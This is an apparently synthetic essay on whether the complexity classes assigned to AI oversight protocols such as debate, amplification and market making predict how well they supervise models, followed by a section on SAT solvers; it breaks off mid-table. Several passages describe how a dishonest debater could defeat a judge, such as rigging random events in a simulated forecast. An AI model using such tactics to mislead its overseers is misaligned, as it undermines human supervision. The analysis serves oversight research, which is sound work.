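# Whether Worst-Case Complexity Predicts Which AI Oversight Protocols Work

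## The claim under test and the terms it uses

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot check directly. Training a system requires some signal of how well it has done, and on many tasks that signal comes from a person who scores the output. This fails when the output is too long or too technical for the person to score. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of training a language model to read hundreds of pages of company records and report which laws the company has broken. An expert could check the answer by reading all the records, but that is a lot of work for one training label.

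Since 2018, researchers have proposed several oversight protocols, which are fixed procedures by which a weaker judge (a person or a weaker model) supervises a stronger AI system, usually with help from other AI systems. At first they had little chance to test these protocols on the systems they had in mind because, as *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) observed, the AI systems of the time were mostly weaker than humans. Much of the early comparison therefore relied on computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time and memory they take to solve. Each protocol is assigned a complexity class, which is roughly the set of problems on which a judge of limited ability would reach the right answer if the AI systems played perfectly. A protocol with a larger class ranks higher. The claim under test is that this ranking reliably predicts how well the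 protocols supervise real systems.

### Decision problems and the worst case

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question that applies to infinitely many inputs. "Is this number prime?" is a decision problem, and "is 91 prime?" is one instance of it. Complexity theorists measure the difficulty of the whole problem, not of a single instance.

They measure it as follows. Each input x has a size, written |x|, which is usually the number of symbols it takes to write x down. An algorithm M takes some number of basic steps on each input. Among all the inputs of size n, take the one on which M is slowest:

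t_M(n) = max { time_M(x) : |x| = n }

The worst-case time of M for a given input size is the largest number of steps M takes on any input of that size. If one input of size 40 takes a billion steps and all the others take ten, the worst-case time for size 40 is a billion. An average would be less pessimistic, but computing it requires first specifying how often each input occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* report the common observation that worst-case complexity is often the more reliable measure of difficulty unless one makes fairly specific assumptions.

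"Asymptotic" means that only the growth of t_M(n) as n increases without limit matters. An algorithm runs in time O(f(n)) if, from some input size onward, its running time stays below a constant multiple of f(n). This ignores constant factors and small inputs, leaving mainly the distinction between polynomial growth (n², n³), which theorists take as the mark of a feasible problem, and exponential growth (2ⁿ), which they take as the mark of an intractable one. At n = 50, n² is 2,500 and 2ⁿ is about a quadrillion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* illustrates the gap with two old procedures. Euclid's method for finding whether two numbers share a factor needs a number of divisions proportional to the number of digits, while factoring a number by trying every smaller one takes twice as long with each added binary digit.

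An asymptotic worst-case result doesn't determine how fast an algorithm runs on any particular input or range of input sizes, so a polynomial algorithm can be too slow to use, and an exponential one can be quick on every input it is given in practice.

### Six classes

A complexity class is the set of all problems solvable within a stated resource limit. Allender, Loui and Regan (2012), in *Complexity Theory*, note that most common problems fall into a few classes, which is a large part of the classes' appeal as a way to compare problems. Six classes come up in work on oversight.

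- P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* uses a jigsaw: putting it together may take a painstaking search through the pieces, but anyone can see at a glance whether a finished one is right.
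- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Working out who wins a board game under perfect play is such a problem, as long as the number of moves is polynomial in the size of the board. The first player wins if she has a move such that, whatever the reply, she has another move, and so on to the end. There may be exponentially many lines of play, but a program can follow them one at a time and reuse the same memory.
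- EXP contains the problems that some algorithm solves in exponential time. Chess on an n × n board belongs here.
- NEXP is to EXP what NP is to P. A "yes" has a proof that takes at most exponential time to check, and the proof itself may be exponentially long.
- R contains every decision problem that some algorithm answers correctly on all inputs, with no limit on time or memory.

Each class contains the one before it. Theorists have proved that P is smaller than EXP, but whether P is smaller than NP is still open. Any ranking by class therefore depends partly on conjecture. If P turned out to equal PSPACE, the three lowest classes in the ranking, P, NP and PSPACE, would be the same class.

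A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it. A fast algorithm for one complete problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. The best-known NP-complete problem is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Completeness is also a worst-case notion. It implies that some SAT formulas are about as hard as anything in NP, but those formulas may be rare or common in practice.

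### The protocols

Irving and colleagues introduced debate, a zero-sum game in which two models see the same question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and a judge then picks the winner. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. One model says Alaska, the other says Bali, and the first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali.

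Amplification helps a person answer a question that is too hard for them to answer alone. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which the person splits the question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the results. The model is then trained to predict the assisted person's answers, which makes it a better assistant for the next round. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the ideal limit of this process, HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), as a massive tree of humans consulting one another.

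*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) introduces recursive reward modelling. A user's feedback trains a reward model, whose scores train an agent. Agents trained in earlier rounds help the user judge the current one. For example, a user training an agent to write fantasy novels would have earlier agents summarise the plot and check the grammar.

Market making also uses two models, but one predicts what the judge will think at the end, and the other produces whatever text would move the judge furthest from that prediction. They repeat this until the prediction stops changing. *AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) compares the result to a stable price in a prediction market, one that no further argument can shift.

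Consultancy is a baseline that experimenters built for comparison with debate. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one of two answers, with an even chance of being assigned the wrong one. The judge questions the consultant before deciding. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) designed consultancy as a pessimistic version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training models on human ratings. They doubled the consultant's length limit so the judge would have as much argument to read as in a debate.

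### From a class to a prediction

The link between these protocols and complexity classes began as an analogy. Irving and colleagues compared learning from a person's demonstrations of a task to P, and learning from a person's scores, when the person can't do the task but can recognize success, to NP. Sometimes a flaw is too subtle for the person to spot, and a second model has to point it out. That criticism may itself be flawed, as may the reply to it, and so on. In their analogy, a debate with enough rounds corresponds to PSPACE. They called these arguments "analogies only" and left it to experiments to determine whether debate works.

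Hubinger extended the idea in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), which sorts all the protocols just described, except consultancy, by the largest class anyone had proved for each. He thought this could show "how far into the superhuman different systems are able to go". In the discussion underneath, he more cautiously described the proofs as something like analogies for how powerful the proposals are in theory.

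Few people, then, have explicitly defended the ranking as a forecast, but it is easy to use it as one without noticing. A commenter on *AI safety via market making* disputed how competitive the scheme would be, arguing in part that it corresponded to NP and debate to PSPACE. Hubinger's list soon put market making above debate. This reversal came from a new proof, not from any measurement. More recently, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) called it "tempting" to conclude from the PSPACE result that a human could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems, then gave reasons not to.

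Getting from a protocol's class to its performance takes four premises.

(A) *The questions that need oversight are hard in the sense that worst-case classes measure.* Lechner and colleagues doubt this. They think even a very capable AI is unlikely to solve worst-case instances of NP-hard problems (those at least as hard as every problem in NP). Where a system such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold seems to do so, they think it has probably learned something about the instances that nature produces. They also suspect that an AI's advantage over people will come less from raw computation than from knowing facts that people have not learned.

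(B) *A human judge is enough like a polynomial-time algorithm.* The proofs model the judge as such an algorithm. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* assumes a human who can reliably solve every problem in P and no others. This overstates what people can do, since P includes sorting and no person can sort a list of a trillion numbers. It also rules out carelessness and bias, because the algorithm in the proof always checks the last step of an argument correctly.

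(C) *Trained models play close to optimally.* A proof that debate reaches PSPACE shows that the side with the right answer has a winning strategy. Training still has to find that strategy, and Lechner and colleagues point out that its existence does not imply that anyone can find it. Guan and colleagues raise the related worry that debate assumes one of the two models argues for the truth, while oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any model will.

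(D) *Given all this, a protocol that reaches a larger class oversees more accurately.* A class is a set of problems on which a guarantee holds, while accuracy is the share of an actual batch of questions that the judge gets right, so a larger class need not mean higher accuracy. If every question in the batch is in NP, for example, a protocol with a guarantee for NP and one with a guarantee for PSPACE should both score perfectly under ideal play. The classes in Hubinger's list are also only lower bounds, so a protocol near the bottom may be stronger than its place suggests. Nor does a protocol's class show how much work the judge must do. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) note in *Debate is efficient with your time* that earlier work had settled what debate can solve in principle without analysing how much of the transcript the judge must inspect.

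The protocols could still work if one of these premises is false. Debate, for example, might work well with human judges for reasons that have little to do with PSPACE. But we would lose the reason for expecting a protocol's complexity class to be informative about whether it works.

### What "predict" could mean

The word "predict" covers three claims of very different strength, and each needs its own verdict.

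Someone choosing which protocol to build would want the complexity classes to predict which protocols perform better. If the class for market making contains the class for debate, market making should perform better when both have the same judge, comparable models and the same questions. This is the most useful kind of prediction and the easiest to refute, since one fair comparison with the opposite result is enough.

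Complexity theory might instead predict where a given protocol fails. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the research agenda of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), calls for using the theory to establish when oversight schemes have desirable equilibria and when they are provably impossible. For this purpose, a proof's assumptions can be more useful than the complexity class it yields. The PSPACE proof for debate, for example, assumes that the honest side can find the flaw in any false argument. Debate is therefore likely to fail where a dishonest model can build an argument whose flaw is too hard for the honest side to find, and theorists can predict this without knowing whether debate works better than amplification.

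The result may instead only explain how a protocol could help at all. One commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* read the proofs this way, as showing how a scheme is supposed to outperform an unaided human. He liked the original debate proof because it works by narrowing down a disagreement, which is also why one might expect debate to favour honesty in practice. He found the newer proofs less compelling because their protocols simulate a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) step by step, and he did not expect any real system to work like that. On this reading, the size of the class hardly matters, and one protocol can have a much better explanation than another with the same class. A protocol can have a good explanation and still do badly in every experiment, for instance because nobody has yet managed to train models to play it well.

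## How a protocol is assigned a complexity class

Placing a protocol in a complexity class requires proving a theorem about it, which requires an exact statement of what the human does, what the model does and what counts as success. Irving and colleagues had such a statement for debate. Hubinger generalised it in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* to cover every scheme on his list.

### What it means to access a class

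Hubinger assumes that the human, H, can solve every problem in P and nothing harder, and that the model, M, has unlimited computing power. He also assumes that H can consult M during training, and that each consultation counts as one step of H's time, however much computation M uses to answer.

Two more terms are needed. A training scheme has a loss function, which is a measure of how badly the model is doing, and an optimal model is one whose loss is as low as possible. A "language" is the set of inputs on which the correct answer to a decision problem is yes. A scheme accesses a class C if:

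for every language L in C, there is a strategy for H such that, for every model M that is optimal given that strategy, M answers "yes" to x exactly when x is in L.

The definition lets H's strategy depend on the language, so H can use one strategy for counting primes and another for chess. It requires that a strategy exist, but not that anyone know how to find it. In Hubinger's proofs, H's strategy is to step through a program that solves the problem, with the model's help. So H already has a correct procedure and lacks only the time or memory to carry it out. Someone deciding whether a company's records show a crime usually has no such procedure.

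The words "every model" also make the definition demanding. Suppose one model reaches the lowest possible loss by answering honestly and another reaches the same loss with some wrong answers. Then the scheme doesn't access the class, because training could produce either one.

Even when a scheme accesses a class, H has no way to check a particular answer. Hubinger says the answers will be right at the optimum, but not that a polynomial-time human could verify them. One commenter on his post pointed out that the proofs reduce trusting the model to trusting that training has reached the optimal equilibrium.

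Proofs of access are lower bounds because they show that a scheme can handle at least the problems in C. Hubinger didn't try to prove that a scheme can handle no others, which would require showing that no strategy of H's works for any problem outside C.

### Debate and PSPACE

The theorem that Irving and colleagues proved says that for any problem in PSPACE, we can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many moves gives the right answer. The proof is two sentences long because it relies on a textbook result. Every instance q of a PSPACE problem translates into a sentence of the form

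∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

where ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for all", and H is a test that runs in polynomial time. Such a sentence describes a game. Alice chooses the values marked ∃ and wants the test to come out true. Bob chooses the values marked ∀ and wants it to come out false. The sentence is true exactly when Alice can win whatever Bob does.

Here is a small example, in which each variable is either true or false:

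there is x, for all y, there is z: (x or y) and (not y or z) and (x or not z)

If Alice starts by making x true, the first and third brackets are true, which leaves only (not y or z). She wins whatever Bob does next, because if he makes y true she can make z true, and if he makes y false the bracket is already true. If she starts by making x false, Bob makes y false, and the first bracket fails whatever she chooses for z. The sentence is therefore true, and Alice can demonstrate this by starting with x true.

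The debaters might set x, then y, then z to true. The judge puts these values into the formula and sees that all three brackets hold. The judge has checked one of eight possible assignments, and would still check only one if there were 100 variables and about 10³⁰ assignments.

Checking one assignment is only informative if Bob played as well as he could. Consider a shorter sentence:

there is x, for all y: (x or y) and (not x or not y)

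The formula holds only when x and y differ, so Bob can always win by copying Alice's value, and the sentence is false. But if Alice plays true and Bob mistakenly plays false, the judge sees values that satisfy the formula and wrongly declares Alice the winner. The judge has learned only that some assignment satisfies the formula. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the satisfiability problem, which is in NP. This is why Irving and colleagues say that direct judging reaches only NP, while optimal play takes debate to PSPACE. Alice can also lose by mistake. In the first example, she could open correctly and then make z false after Bob makes y true.

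The number of moves in a debate determines its class. With no moves, the judge answers alone, which gives P. With one move, Alice offers something and the judge checks it, which gives NP. With two, Alice has to offer an x that wins against every possible reply y, which gives Σ₂P. These are the first levels of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes in which each level allows one more alternation between "there is" and "for all". A debate with a fixed number of moves n reaches the n-th level, ΣₙP. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE.

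The holiday debate is a two-move game. If the judge can compare any two destinations, Alice has to name the best one, because otherwise Bob will name a better one and win. Amplification can also find the best destination, but Irving and colleagues point out that the depth of its tree of subquestions must grow with the logarithm of the number of destinations. A million destinations would require about 20 levels of pairwise comparisons. They still matched both protocols to PSPACE, because a difference of this size doesn't affect the class.

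Their example of counting primes shows how a debate can settle a question about exponentially many things. Suppose Alice falsely claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She must divide her count between the two halves of the range, and she claims four from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob points to the upper half. She splits her three into two from 8 to 11 and one from 12 to 15, and Bob points to 8 to 11. She then claims one prime in {8, 9} and one in {10, 11}. Bob points to {8, 9}, and she must name either 8 or 9 as prime. The judge only has to check that her counts add up and test one number for primality.

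This takes n splits for the numbers below 2ⁿ. A similar procedure checks a simulation that runs for exponentially many steps. Alice states the result at the midpoint and at the end, Bob says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step.

All this takes little computation for the judge but a great deal for the debaters. Bob has to know which of Alice's two counts is wrong, and the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, or about 10³⁰ when n is 200. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) treats the honest side's reliance on exponential work as a limitation of the original framework.

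PSPACE is also an upper bound on what debate can solve under these rules, because working out who wins takes only polynomial memory, as it does for a board game with polynomially many moves. Debate's place in the ranking is therefore exact, unlike those of the schemes that Hubinger analysed with Turing machines.

### Simulating a Turing machine through questions

A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite set of internal states. The current state and the symbol under the head determine what the machine writes, which way the head moves, and the next state. In Hubinger's proofs, H uses a strategy under which an optimal model must correctly report what such a machine would do.

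In amplification, the model learns to predict the answer H would give with the model's help. At the lowest possible loss, the two agree on every question q:

M(q) = H(q, M)

H therefore needs a strategy that makes this equation force correct answers. In the version that *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* gives for weak HCH, where H can only exchange ordinary text with the model, the strategy has two rules:

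1. Given the original problem, ask M what the machine does from its starting position, and repeat the answer.
2. Given any position (the state, the contents of the tape and where the head is), work out the next step. If the machine stops there, report whether it accepted or rejected. If not, ask M about the new position and repeat the answer.

H is right about every position one step from the end, because the second rule gives the answer directly. M agrees with H, so M is right about those positions too. Then H is right about positions two steps from the end, and so on back to the start. The only slow part is copying the tape, which takes polynomial time if the tape is polynomially long. So weak HCH accesses PSPACE.

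A machine that runs for exponentially many steps can fill exponentially many cells, and a question containing the whole tape would then be too long for H to read. H can instead ask for the state and the symbol under the head at step i, or for the symbol j cells away from the head at step i. The answer to each depends on a few similar answers about step i − 1, and the answers for step 0 are known. The questions stay short because even exponentially large step and cell numbers have few digits (2¹⁰⁰ has 31). H calculates a step by which the machine must have stopped and asks for its state at that step. This strategy shows that weak HCH accesses EXP. It doesn't extend to machines that run for doubly exponential time, because the step numbers would be too long to read.

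A human asked about step 2¹⁰⁰ consults another human about the step before it, and so on for 2¹⁰⁰ levels. Irving and colleagues had matched amplification to recursion of polynomial depth, which gives PSPACE, the same class as debate. Amplification goes beyond debate in this proof because the chain of consultations can be exponentially long, while a debate still has only polynomially many moves. This doesn't seem like a reason to expect amplification to provide better supervision in practice.

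Strong HCH allows pointers, short references to text stored elsewhere. H can store a Turing machine's tape as a chain of cells, each with pointers to its neighbours, and move the head without reading the rest of the tape. Each step of the machine then takes a constant amount of work, apart from copying out the problem. Neither the tape nor the running time needs a limit, so the strategy works for any machine that eventually stops, and strong HCH therefore accesses R. In his summary of the results for the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah made explicit that the pointers must be impossible to tamper with.

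Market making needs a different strategy because the information comes from an adversary that is trying to change the model's prediction. Hubinger has H ignore every argument that isn't in a set format. In the version with pointers, an acceptable argument says that one step of the machine leads from one position to another, and that the model predicts "accept" (or "reject") for the new position. H can check the single step. If the model makes a wrong prediction about a position one step from the end, the adversary can show H the correct last step, and H will then give the correct verdict, which contradicts the prediction. So only correct predictions are stable at that position, and the same reasoning extends backwards to the start. In equilibrium the adversary earns nothing, but without it, nothing would rule out the wrong predictions. This strategy gives R with pointers and EXP without them,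 where H can use the questions about single cells instead.

Hubinger's proof for recursive reward modelling is indirect: he shows that a user could make the scheme behave like amplification. He reduces it to single-step tasks and has the human score each answer by how close it is to the one H would give with the model's help. The best-scoring model is then the one amplification would have produced, so the two schemes have the same complexity class. He treats approval-based amplification, in which the human scores the model's answers instead of providing answers to copy, in the same way. The proof is not evidence of how well recursive reward modelling works when a user instead has earlier agents help judge a fantasy novel.

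### Cross-examination

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe work at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 on how evaluators could get correct answers from experts in fields the evaluators don't know. One result was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of its opponent that hasn't seen the rest of the debate. Adding cross-examination raises debate's complexity class from PSPACE to NEXP.

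The proof of a "yes" answer to a problem in NEXP can be exponentially long, far too long to state in a debate. But such a proof can be laid out as a huge table that records a machine's tape at every step as it checks the proof, so that any error shows up in a few neighbouring cells. Alice claims to have a table without errors. Bob names a place where he thinks there is an error and asks several copies of Alice for the contents of the cells there, one cell per copy. The judge checks whether those cells are consistent with each other.

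The copies don't know what Bob has alleged or what he asked the others, so they can't adjust their answers. Each has to answer from a table that Alice chose beforehand. If an error-free table exists, she can use it and Bob will find nothing wrong. If none exists, her table contains an error and an optimal Bob will find it. In an ordinary debate, Alice could make up the contents of each cell as Bob asked about it, without ever having a complete table.

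### How the list changed in six days

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, published on 16 July 2020, placed weak HCH, approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling in PSPACE alongside debate. It placed market making in EXP, and Hubinger pointed out that it was the only scheme in that class. A commenter replied with a proof sketch that weak HCH and similar proposals also reach EXP, using questions about whether a given cell has a given value at a given time. Hubinger answered that he had already adapted his market-making proof to amplification and was preparing it for publication. He had originally used the proof only for market making because he wasn't sure it would generalise. He published his revised list on 22 July.

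| Scheme | 16 July 2020 | 22 July 2020 | What the proof uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | P | P | The model copies a polynomial-time human |
| Debate | PSPACE | PSPACE | A game with polynomially many moves |
| Amplification with weak HCH | PSPACE | EXP | Questions about single cells at single steps |
| Approval-based amplification | PSPACE | EXP | Scores that reproduce amplification |
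| Recursive reward modelling | PSPACE | EXP | Scores that reproduce amplification |
| Market making | EXP | EXP | Questions about single cells at single steps |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | NEXP | Copies that can't see the debate |
| Amplification with strong HCH | R | R | Pointers |
| Market making with pointers | R | R | Pointers |

The Alignment Newsletter issue with Shah's summary went up about five hours before the revision. The summary gave EXP as the class reached by market making and PSPACE as the class reached by the forms of amplification, which was out of date by that evening.

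The schemes themselves had not changed. Recursive reward modelling is the clearest case. Leike and colleagues had shown in 2018 that it reaches NP, Hubinger raised this to PSPACE, and six days later it was in EXP. Anyone who had preferred market making to amplification because market making had the higher class would have been relying on a difference between two proofs. At least for the schemes in the EXP row, the ranking reflected how much had been proved so far. The entries are still lower bounds and could change again. Hubinger warned that he isn't a complexity theorist and suspected that many of his proofs were uglier than necessary.

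The ranking is not entirely an accident, because debate's rules limit it to PSPACE and no cleverer proof can raise that limit unless the rules change. But the revised list suggests that small changes in the rules matter more than the choice of scheme. Amplification and market making both reach EXP without pointers and R with them, so adding pointers changes their class while switching between them does not. Debate starts below the pointer-free versions of both, but moves above them when a debater can question a copy of its opponent. The list has no entry for debate with pointers, so it doesn't show whether amplification with pointers has an advantage over debate or only benefits from a feature that debate could also have.

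### What proponents take the classes to show

Hubinger hoped that the classes would show how far beyond human ability a scheme could take us. Under his definition, a larger class means that a human could trust an optimal model on more problems without being able to check its answers. This suggests that, if two schemes are otherwise alike, the one with the larger class should help people more in noticing a model's mistakes. But the schemes on the list differ in other ways too, and the proofs don't show how much those differences matter.

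One commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* thought that a very large class was a bad sign. The commenter argued that if no physical machine can solve problems outside P in practice, no machine can implement the equilibria in these proofs, so safety arguments about those equilibria don't apply to anything we could train. Hubinger accepted that the arguments might not apply to real models. He thought the schemes also needed guarantees that hold away from equilibrium, but he didn't count this against them.

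Irving and colleagues didn't expect tractable machine learning to achieve all of PSPACE. They took their result to show that, at least in theory, supervision need not be what limits a system, so its performance could depend only on the capacity of the models and our ability to train them. If that's right, a protocol with a class larger than PSPACE adds little, because raising the limit won't improve the answers of a model that can't reach the limit debate already imposes.

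Irving and colleagues also gave an example in which the protocol fails even though its class stays the same. The procedure for checking a long simulation assumes that each step has a definite outcome. If the steps involve chance, as in a weather forecast, a dishonest Alice can choose the random events so that every step looks plausible but the final result is wildly improbable. Bob can't point to any one step as false. In theory, this is easy to fix by making the random numbers part of the question, and debate still reaches PSPACE. But they thought that realistic agents probably couldn't learn the repaired protocol, especially in a chaotic environment, and they left finding a natural way to debate such simulations as an open problem. Many questions we'd want to ask a powerful AI system call for forecasts of this kind.

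Shah saw the theorems as a check on whether a scheme makes sense. In the Alignment Newsletter, he said debate's proof illustrates how its mechanism turns a weak ability into a stronger one. He agreed that the theorems don't apply directly to reality, because models won't reach the optimal loss and humans can't solve arbitrary polynomial-time problems. He compared the theorems to proofs that a reinforcement learning algorithm converges to the best policy under idealised conditions. Engineers never meet those conditions, but Shah had much more faith in an algorithm that started with such a proof and was then modified based on experience.

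That seems a reasonable use of the results, but it doesn't support the ranking. An algorithm either has a convergence proof or lacks one, and by 22 July every scheme in the table had the equivalent of one. Shah's comparison with reinforcement learning would favour any of them over a scheme with no proof, but choosing among them requires looking at the mechanism in each proof. Shah did this in preferring debate's original proof to the Turing-machine simulations, which rely on questions nobody would use to supervise an AI system, such as what is in cell 40 of a tape at step one trillion.

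In its agenda, the UK AI Security Institute is less concerned with ranking schemes by complexity class than with the conditions under which a scheme has good equilibria. Two schemes in the same class can need very different conditions. Another commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* compared debate with interactive proofs, in which a single powerful prover tries to convince a polynomial-time verifier who can ask random questions. Like debate, interactive proofs reach exactly PSPACE. The commenter cited the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who illustrates the result by saying that a superintelligent alien could prove to us which side has a winning strategy in chess. When OpenAI recruited Aaronson in 2022, its alignment team wanted to know whether theorems like this one could help a weak but trustworthy verifier control a powerful AI.

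An interactive proof needs no opponent, because the verifier's random questions will catch a dishonest prover with high probability, whatever the prover does. In a debate, a false claim survives if the opponent fails to find the flaw. The interactive proof therefore gives a much better guarantee to a supervisor who can't tell whether training has succeeded, even though both methods are assigned the same complexity class. However, the verifier has to translate the problem into algebra, and nobody knows how to do that when a person's judgement decides which answer is right.

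## Why SAT solvers succeed on an NP-complete problem

Premise (A) relies on a problem's worst-case class being a good guide to how hard its instances are in practice. SAT is a good test because it is the standard NP-complete problem and engineers have spent decades trying to solve it.

A SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins variables or their negations with "or". An assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies the formula if it makes every clause true. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, a number with about 301,000 digits when n is a million. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi (2010) recalled that people were scared of the problem when he was a graduate student. But by 2010, he wrote, solvers in wide industrial use routinely handled formulas with more than a million variables.

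### How conflict-driven clause learning works

The solvers behind this success use conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL, which dates from the mid-1990s. It extends an older search procedure that sets variables one at a time and backs up whenever a clause fails. Here is a formula small enough to follow by hand:

1. a or b
2. not a or b
3. not c or d
4. not e or f
5. not b or not e or not f
6. not b or e or g
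7. not b or e or not g

**Decide and propagate.** The solver starts by guessing that a is true. Clause 2 now holds only if b is true, so the solver sets b to true. Developers call the guess a decision and the forced step unit propagation. No other clause forces a value yet, so the solver guesses that c is true, and clause 3 forces d to be true. Then it guesses that e is true, and clause 4 forces f to be true.

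**The solver learns a clause from a conflict.** Now b, e and f are all true, which violates clause 5. The older procedure would undo the last guess and try making e false. CDCL first traces the cause of the conflict. Making e true forced f to be true, so b and e can't both be true, whatever the other variables are. The solver adds this to the formula as clause 8, "not b or not e", which rules out 32 of the 128 possible assignments.

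The guess about c had nothing to do with the conflict, so the solver discards the values of c, d, e and f and jumps back to the point where it had set only a and b. Clause 8 now forces e to be false, clause 6 forces g to be true, and clause 7 fails. The solver traces the cause again. If b is true, clauses 6 and 7 together require e to be true, but clause 8 requires e to be false. So b must be false, and the solver adds "not b" as clause 9.

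Clause 9 doesn't depend on any guess, so the solver jumps back to the beginning and sets b to false. Clause 2 forces a to be false, and clause 1 fails. This time there is no guess to undo, so no assignment satisfies the formula.

The solver ran into three conflicts. The older procedure, guessing in the same order, would have run into eight, because it would have run into the same problem with b for each combination of values of a and c. Solvers for industrial formulas also use rules of thumb to choose the next variable, and they occasionally restart the search while keeping the clauses they have learned.

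### Results from recent competitions

The SAT Competition runs solvers on a new set of formulas, allowing 5,000 seconds per formula in the main track. An answer of "unsatisfiable" counts only if the solver also produces a proof that a separate program can check within a time limit. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main-track winner solved 327 of the 400 formulas. The best parallel solver solved 337, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per formula.

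The main-track winner in 2026 solved 276 formulas, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by SAtRes, a research group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The formulas change every year, and the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* allowed for between 300 and 600 of them, so a lower count than in earlier years need not mean that solvers got worse. The parallel results are more informative. The group's solver, Mallob, solved 300 formulas on 32 cores with 1,000 seconds per formula, and 301 on 800 cores with 200 seconds per formula, which is five times as much processor time. Coordinating 800 cores wastes some of that time, but the remaining formulas are probably much harder for solvers of this type.

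The competition results don't show how often solvers succeed in everyday use. The SAT Competition has asked entrants to submit their own formulas, including at least ten that MiniSat, an older solver, can't solve within a minute but the entrant's own solver can solve within an hour. Industrial users presumably have many formulas that are easier or harder than these. *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues, 2017) describes solving real formulas with millions of variables and clauses as routine, and says that this has perplexed both theorists and solver developers for two decades.

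### Is it the structure of the formulas?

The usual explanation is that industrial formulas have some structure that solvers exploit. Researchers look for this structure by drawing a formula as a graph, with a point for each variable and a line between any two variables that share a clause.

In many industrial formulas the variables fall into communities, groups with many lines inside them and few between them. The standard measure of this is modularity, which for a given division into groups is the fraction of lines that fall inside groups minus the fraction expected if the lines were placed at random, with each point keeping the same number of lines. A value near 1 means the groups are almost separate. Zulkoski and colleagues found an average of 0.75 for industrial formulas and 0.14 for random ones. It seems natural that a solver would do well on a formula it can work through one group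 at a time.

But high modularity can't guarantee that a formula is easy. Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016), in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure*, proved that SAT remains NP-hard even if we allow only formulas with modularity as close to 1 as we like. Their proof turns an arbitrary formula into a highly modular one:

- Add a new variable x, and add the clause "x or y or z" for every pair of existing variables y and z. Setting x to true satisfies all the new clauses, so they don't affect whether the formula is satisfiable. They do connect every variable to every other.
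- Make 100 copies of the result, with different variable names in each copy. The graph now consists of 100 tightly connected groups with no lines between them, and its modularity is at least 0.99.

The new formula is satisfiable exactly when the original one was, so a fast method for all highly modular formulas would give a fast method for all of SAT.

Nobody in industry writes formulas like these, so the proof doesn't settle whether modular formulas are usually easy. Mull and colleagues studied a random model that other researchers had designed to imitate the community structure of industrial formulas. They proved that unsatisfiable formulas from this model almost always take CDCL exponential time, even when modularity is high, if there are few enough communities. The limit grows like n^(1/10), where n is the number of variables, so it is only about four for a million variables (ignoring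 a constant factor), but their experiments suggest that the result also holds with many more communities. Industrial formulas that CDCL solves easily must therefore have some property besides high modularity that makes them easy.

A second candidate explanation is a small backdoor, a set of variables that, once set correctly, lets unit propagation solve the rest of the formula. Zulkoski and colleagues cite earlier work that found backdoors of about 1 per cent of the variables in many satisfiable industrial formulas. In a formula with a million variables, a backdoor of that size has 10,000 variables and 2^10,000 possible settings. A solver can't try them all, so the existence of the backdoor doesn't explain how the solver finds a good setting.

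Treewidth, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree, has better theory behind it. Some algorithms solve SAT in time that is exponential only in the treewidth, so they are fast on any formula with small treewidth. However, the estimates that Zulkoski and colleagues computed for industrial formulas averaged about a third of the number of variables. These are upper bounds, and the true values may be lower, but for a formula with a million variables, a guarantee that is exponential in a third of a million is useless. Mull and colleagues also point out that these algorithms are not CDCL, so their existence doesn't explain why CDCL is fast.

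Zulkoski and colleagues tested how well all these measures explain solving time. They ran the solver that won the 2016 competition on about 7,000 formulas and fitted statistical models to the logarithm of its running time. The table gives each model's adjusted R², roughly the share of the variation in log solving time that the model explains. "Crafted" formulas encode mathematical puzzles. "Agile" formulas all come from SAGE, a program that tests other software. The fourth row uses a variant of backdoors that takes learning and restarts into account.

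| Measures in the model | Industrial | Crafted | Agile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size only (variables, clauses and their ratio) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
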